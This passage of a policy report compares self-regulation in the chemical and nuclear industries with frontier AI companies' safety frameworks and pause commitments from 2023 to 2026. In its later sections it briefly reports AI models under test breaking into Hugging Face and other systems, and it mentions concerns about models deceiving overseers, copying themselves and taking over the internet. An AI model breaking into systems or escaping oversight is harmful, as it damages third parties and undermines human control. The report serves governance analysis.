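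An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical to illustrate the method. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes after Dow joins for this reason, the programme is the likely cause.

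With this correction, members' plants produced 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The method could mislead if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, because it would count the resulting pollution as an effect of the programme. But neither study found any sign that members cut pollution faster than non-members.

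King and Lenox suggest how a safety programme might make safety worse. Membership makes a careless company look careful, so campaigners and regulators may focus elsewhere. A company that joined to escape pressure can then do less about safety than it would have done outside the programme.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. This time they used the pressure companies faced over pollution, which gave them a reason to join but should not directly affect accidents.

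By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. That implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme and 1.3 with it. A second method, which matched members with similar-looking non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

The gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution. Another is that the first method gives a larger drop in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes (5.75 per 100 plants) than in accidents of all kinds, which is hard to explain unless other accidents increased. The assumption about pollution could also fail, because a company under pressure from environmental regulators may tighten its management generally and so have fewer accidents.

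Both studies by the two economists cover the same period and many of the same plants, so differences in the sample probably do not explain why pollution rose and accidents fell. A better explanation, which also applied to accidents and dust in coal mines, is that a company suffers losses from an explosion immediately, but few neighbours can tell whether a plant is emitting more than it should.

The benefit may also have been temporary. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), Li, Khanna and Vidovic used a similar statistical model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Members may have become less careful, or other companies may have caught up. In 1992, the federal workplace safety agency had introduced rules to prevent major chemical accidents that applied whether or not a company had joined Responsible Care.

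### What outside certification changed

Critics had long said the programme needed independent checks. In 2002 the trade association decided to require them, and from 2005 every member had to get certification from an outside auditor and renew it every three years.

Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

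The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors certified a company's management system. A plant can have good written procedures for controlling waste and still release a lot of it. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen by 45 per cent since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 per cent as more facilities reported them. Without figures for non-members, it is impossible to tell from these numbers what the programme achieved.

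### Why the nuclear programme worked better

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every US nuclear utility (26 in 2010) | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies in the 1990s |
| Who checks | Visiting teams of specialists | Mostly the companies themselves |
| What they check | How well the plant performs | Whether the company has the right procedures |
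| Penalties | Higher insurance costs, loss of cover, NRC action | Expulsion, never used by 2000 |
| Role of government | The NRC inspects the same plants and can close them | Regulators enforce the law but not the codes |

Shared fate, the idea behind the title of Rees's book, is the usual explanation for INPO's success. Place made the same argument in an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, saying that a significant event at any nuclear plant causes problems for the whole industry. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, for example, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors, though none had been damaged.

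But chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, and it did not make them cut pollution faster. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up Responsible Care. Fading memories of Bhopal may explain part of this decline in harm. If Responsible Care caused the rest, it protected companies from the effects of each other's accidents without making them cleaner, and gave them less reason to police one another.

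Even under shared fate, a company can save money on safety while the others protect the industry's reputation, as in the earlier model. INPO addresses this by showing the chief executives which companies are falling behind and by making poor performance expensive. It helps that there are few enough chief executives to meet in one room, and that utilities traditionally faced little competition, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival.

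Rees also considered the NRC important, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox concluded from the contrast between the industries that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The later studies of certification suggest that outsiders are not enough if they check only procedures and cannot penalize poor results.

Nearly all the differences favoured INPO, and there are only two industries to compare, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. That makes it risky to borrow one part of the arrangement by itself. The same risk applies to proposals for AI companies. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power for such proposals.

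### The nuclear regulator since 2025

INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC being willing to close a plant even when the government wants more nuclear power. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit major rules to the White House for review. In May he signed four orders to speed up nuclear construction, one of which set deadlines for the NRC's licensing decisions and required it to overhaul its rules. In June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

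By April 2026 the NRC was moving resources from oversight to licensing at the direction of the White House, and it planned to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, defended many of the changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

If the NRC inspects plants less because it relies on INPO, INPO loses some of the threat that makes utilities listen to it. INPO was examining Peach Bottom closely in 1985 and 1986, but it took an NRC order to stop the reactors. The case for fewer inspections is that plants run much more reliably than they did in the 1980s and INPO already examines them closely. Place told Gallier that almost 70 per cent of the plants INPO monitors needed only its lightest level of attention, and that INPO's working relationship with the NRC had not changed.

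New companies may also weaken the industry's shared discipline. The Department of Energy is running a pilot programme that lets developers build test reactors with new designs under its authority instead of the NRC's. Of the nine companies taking part, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not yet benefited from it. An accident at one of their reactors could still damage every established utility.

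Most of these companies are years from selling electricity, and some may join later. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies and begun talks with five more. Oklo, one of the pilot companies, hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, another pilot company, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

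## How frontier AI companies made and weakened safety commitments, 2023 to mid-2026

The nuclear and chemical industries set up shared safety programmes after disasters. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing safety rules in 2023 without having had a disaster, and they were planning mostly for abilities that no model had yet. Their most demanding rule was a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, and by mid-2026 they were retreating from it.

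### The first frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy focused on catastrophes that a model might directly cause, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own.

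OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

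Google DeepMind announced its own framework on 17 May 2024 in the post *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The framework listed seven "critical capability levels", and the company planned to test for them at regular intervals as models grew. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the document "doesn't contain commitments".

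Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company set for itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then compared the existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development and deployment among the features they shared.

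### What a pause commitment required

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate for the risk. Anthropic made the most explicit one, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. The company called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

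The promise depended on catching a dangerous ability before it fully developed. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous.

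Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests should raise an alarm from 10 units upward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below 10 units, finds nothing, and tests it again just below 40. The second test raises the alarm while the model is still a third below the danger point.

If the safeguards for the next level were already in place when the alarm came, training could continue. If not, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

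Anthropic also promised to manage its finances to support a long pause, which could ruin a company that depends on selling its newest model. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it wrote that it would not accept a danger in its own models because other companies' models posed the same danger. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments first.

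No outside party enforced these commitments. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic revised its policy first, in October 2024. It kept the pause commitment but loosened some of the related testing rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted several small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to give the promised sixfold margin. The new policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that rushing made tests worse and that nobody yet knew how to measure the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic still changed its rules to fit its practice, as NASA once had with its limits on O-ring damage.

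A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 made a more important change. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected that kind of reasoning a year earlier.

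OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later and got much more attention for it. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described the limits it had set in 2023 in a report on its voluntary commitments, but it replaced those limits on 15 April. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, to handle it through other policies.

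OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduces a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

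These conditions limit OpenAI somewhat, but the last one ties its minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself decides whether it is met. The change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

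The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the last to contain the pause rule. It also narrowed the level 3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied that standard. The standard no longer had to prevent theft by employees who could get access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that this exclusion barely affected the risk because so few people had such access.

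On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress:

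- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Neither covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, but under the old rule pausing had been an obligation.

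| Date | Company | What it must do if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | Pause, whatever rivals do, except in an extreme emergency |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Not release above "medium" risk; not develop further above "high" |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Pause, but it may lower the required safeguards if a rival lacks them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Not release at "High"; halt development at "Critical"; it may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them |
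| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Delay only if it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful |

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will take the lead and set the pace, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI similarly defended its clause by saying that a rival's unsafe release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

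Whether the argument holds depends on how the careful company uses its position as a leading developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that its model carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 5 per cent, for a total of about 6 per cent. If the careful company stops, the total falls to 5 per cent. Staying in the race is safer only if its research, example and lobbying bring the rival's risk below 4 per cent, which is possible but which nobody has measured. Every company can also reason this way. If six companies each add 1 per cent and each continues because its own share is small, the total is again about 6 per cent.

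Anthropic had already planned for competition in 2023, but by its own account, its view of governments and of the tests had since changed. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable. Instead, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The tests had proved less decisive than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security able to stop the most capable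 state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for changing the rule openly. But critics saw a broken promise, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely agreed. It also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't, which matters more for the industry. In the earlier model, a firm complies only if it expects enough rivals to comply, so the best-known complier does extra damage when it leaves.

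### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, is the broadest comparison of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

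| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The companies' own documents support this for Anthropic and OpenAI, though OpenAI's 2025 framework weakened its pledge without voiding it. The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but if critics of the company's 2024 framework were right, it had promised less to begin with. The case against Meta is the weakest of the four,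 and the institute's main recommendations to it concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits rather than pausing.

The Future of Life Institute grades the companies and also campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Fortune (2025) quoted its president, Max Tegmark, in an article about criticism of OpenAI's rival clause. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies did not.

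The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. They relied mostly on public information and could not check what companies said about themselves. A company may therefore get a worse grade than its practices deserve if it discloses little, or a better one if it writes a good policy and ignores it. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

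The grades are a poor guide to erosion. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped the most explicit pause commitment in the industry, yet its overall grade stayed the same and its safety framework was still the highest rated. The written findings are more useful because readers can compare them with the companies' documents. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's new policy does allow it to go ahead when the risk across the industry is high, but its board and its trust must both approve, and it must publish its reasoning.

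### What became stronger

Before September 2023, no frontier company had published a safety framework of this kind. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had, and several had made theirs more detailed. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added to its framework the risk that a model might deceive the people overseeing it, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. It later added manipulation and the use of models inside the company. The early frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets some of those laws.

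Some safeguards also improved. To meet its level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025 and says the policy led it to develop them. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic's account is the best evidence that the frameworks changed what companies did, although the company is assessing its own policy.

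Outside scrutiny has grown but remains limited. The index praised OpenAI for strong external testing, but under its framework OpenAI commits to such tests only if it thinks a model warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out important information. None of Anthropic's models triggered this requirement in February 2026. Since April, the company's trust has been able to request a review even when none is required, and it must approve the reviewers.

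Most of these gains concern what companies write down and disclose. Studies of Responsible Care found that certifying procedures did little to improve chemical plants' performance. Similarly, a risk report does not by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it does make it harder for the company to lower its safeguards unnoticed.

### Erosion or revision

The case for calling this revision is that the rules were new and the companies expected to change them. Anthropic compared its first policy to "building the airplane while flying it". It had left the higher levels undefined, and some of its early testing rules proved unworkable. NASA's engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, and lenders once checked incomes, but Anthropic's promise to stop may never have been put to the test. Its account of what the policy achieved lists new safeguards but no pause.

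Anthropic's promise spread beyond the company in roughly the way a safety norm starts. Within months of the announcement, Anthropic's two main rivals had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Many companies made a version of the same promise at the Seoul summit, and outsiders objected loudly when Anthropic withdrew its own.

One way to distinguish revision from erosion is to ask whether a company may now proceed with a model that its earlier policy would have delayed. Suppose a company's safeguards are six months from ready and a careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause in that case, and its 2026 policy does not. Changing the interval between tests or replacing a bad test with a better one can be revision. Removing the duty to pause is erosion under the definition this report uses for the other industries, because it lowers what the norm requires, even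 if the reasons are good.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Anthropic therefore kept the commitment while doing so was fairly easy and withdrew it when it was about to become harder. Rasmussen's account of steady competitive pressure fits this better than Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because Anthropic saw the departure clearly and argued for it in public.

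Recovery is also harder to recognise because no company is known to have paused. A coal mine or a bank can return to standards it once met, but an AI company that restored its 2023 wording would only be restoring a promise. Evidence of recovery would be a company stopping because it had reached one of its own thresholds and found its safeguards inadequate, even though a rival kept going.

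## Attempts to restore or enforce safety norms in frontier AI

While AI companies were loosening their promises to pause, legislators in California, New York and the European Union were making safety frameworks compulsory. After a serious incident in July 2026, the heads of the leading companies also began calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI stopped some of its training.

### What the laws require

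California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger.

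California's SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each company writes its own rules and may change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore fine a company for breaking its own rules but not for weakening them. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause rule, and nothing in it prevented the change.

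New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the severe risks of their most capable models. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may develop or release a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It must also report to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test the model. Of the three laws, this comes closest to a pause commitment backed by a regulator, although the company still proposes the limit. Anthropic,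 OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
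| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

The fines differ enormously in practice. OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news service Yicai. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes, while 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $800 million. A company weighing a month's delay to an important model therefore has little reason to fear California's fine but might well fear the EU's.

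### Export controls on Anthropic

The US government has no comparable safety law, but in June 2026 it showed that it could take a model off the market within days. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

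In October, the legal publication Lawfare described this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Losing its two best models for 19 days must have cost Anthropic far more than any fine under SB 53.

But the intervention did little to establish a norm, because nobody outside the government knows what standard it applied. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. When a federal inspector orders miners out of part of a coal mine, the operator learns which rule it broke and what it must fix. An AI company that doesn't know the standard has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but not necessarily a reason to build better safeguards.

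### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models during tests the same month.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter did not commit any employer to anything. But these companies depend on a small number of researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere, so the researchers' opinions matter more than those of most employees.

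Senior figures soon took up the idea. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might need to slow down as AI automated more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that AI agents acting on their own could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. He proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments.

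Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

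A joint move can restore a norm in the earlier model, but this one was hard to act on because none of the four had named a speed, a date or a test for checking whether the others were keeping their word.

Altman did give something up to support his statement. He said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons. OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and Liu reports that some investors were disappointed by the company's growth.

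David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In this case, leading companies might support expensive rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies often benefit from such rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Companies with a real safety problem would ask for much the same law as companies seeking protection. Sacks's challenge is still a fair test, because a company that slows down by itself gains no protection from competitors.

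The other main objection was that American restraint would let Chinese developers catch up. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts much of this argument, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

Signs of concern have since appeared in China. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that month, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. Neither event is evidence that a Chinese company has delayed a model.

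### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the major US AI companies and published an agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Under the four-point agreement, companies will adopt controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. The companies will also give internal staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Independent outsiders will assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review progress.

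Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". That week, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months before the July incident, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Like the Thiokol engineers before the *Challenger* launch, people close to the problem seem to have foreseen it.

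In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the voluntary agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. One clear advantage over the safety frameworks of 2023 is that six companies made the same promises on the same day.

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC, the stock market regulator. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts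 work with a 120-day clock*). It isn't clear what the task force could do to a company that ignored it, though the June export controls suggest other parts of the government could do a lot.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

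Outsiders will be able to check most of these steps, which is an improvement on promising to be careful. But the agreement is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also choose its own auditor, much as audit firms chose their own reviewers before the Enron scandal.

### Proposals for a standards body and new legislation

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a more permanent arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. That model is demanding, because brokers cannot leave the organisation and keep trading with the public, and the SEC supervises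 it. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the AI industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation of this kind.

Musk suggested in September that the leading companies, including three or four from China, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them. But they might go easy on each other, or use the tests to learn about a competitor's technology.

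Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change how companies behave unless somebody also sets standards, passes on the results of failed tests and makes companies fix the problems. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require companies to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supported pacing through government incentives and joint action by companies, but said only that concrete proposals on pacing would come "soon".

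Amodei went into more detail in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

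Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and makes no progress on the next one during the wait. Each cycle would then take 240 to 270 days, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could continue working with older models.

Waits of 60 to 90 days per model could let Chinese companies catch up. If American companies had a six-month lead and Chinese companies kept their present speed, the lead would be gone after two or three models. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on copying American models. If it partly does, a slower American pace would also slow Chinese companies, and the lead would last longer.

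Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too. If Anthropic only wanted to protect itself from competitors, it would be odd for it to want the government to have the power to block training, because officials could use that power against Anthropic, as the Commerce Department had used export controls in June. But a company that expects regulation anyway might still prefer to write the first draft. Congress is also far from passing the plan. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete, and called consensus "elusive".

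### OpenAI's pauses in training

The clearest change in conduct came in August, before Amodei's first essay and the White House accord. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. The framework obliged OpenAI to slow development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

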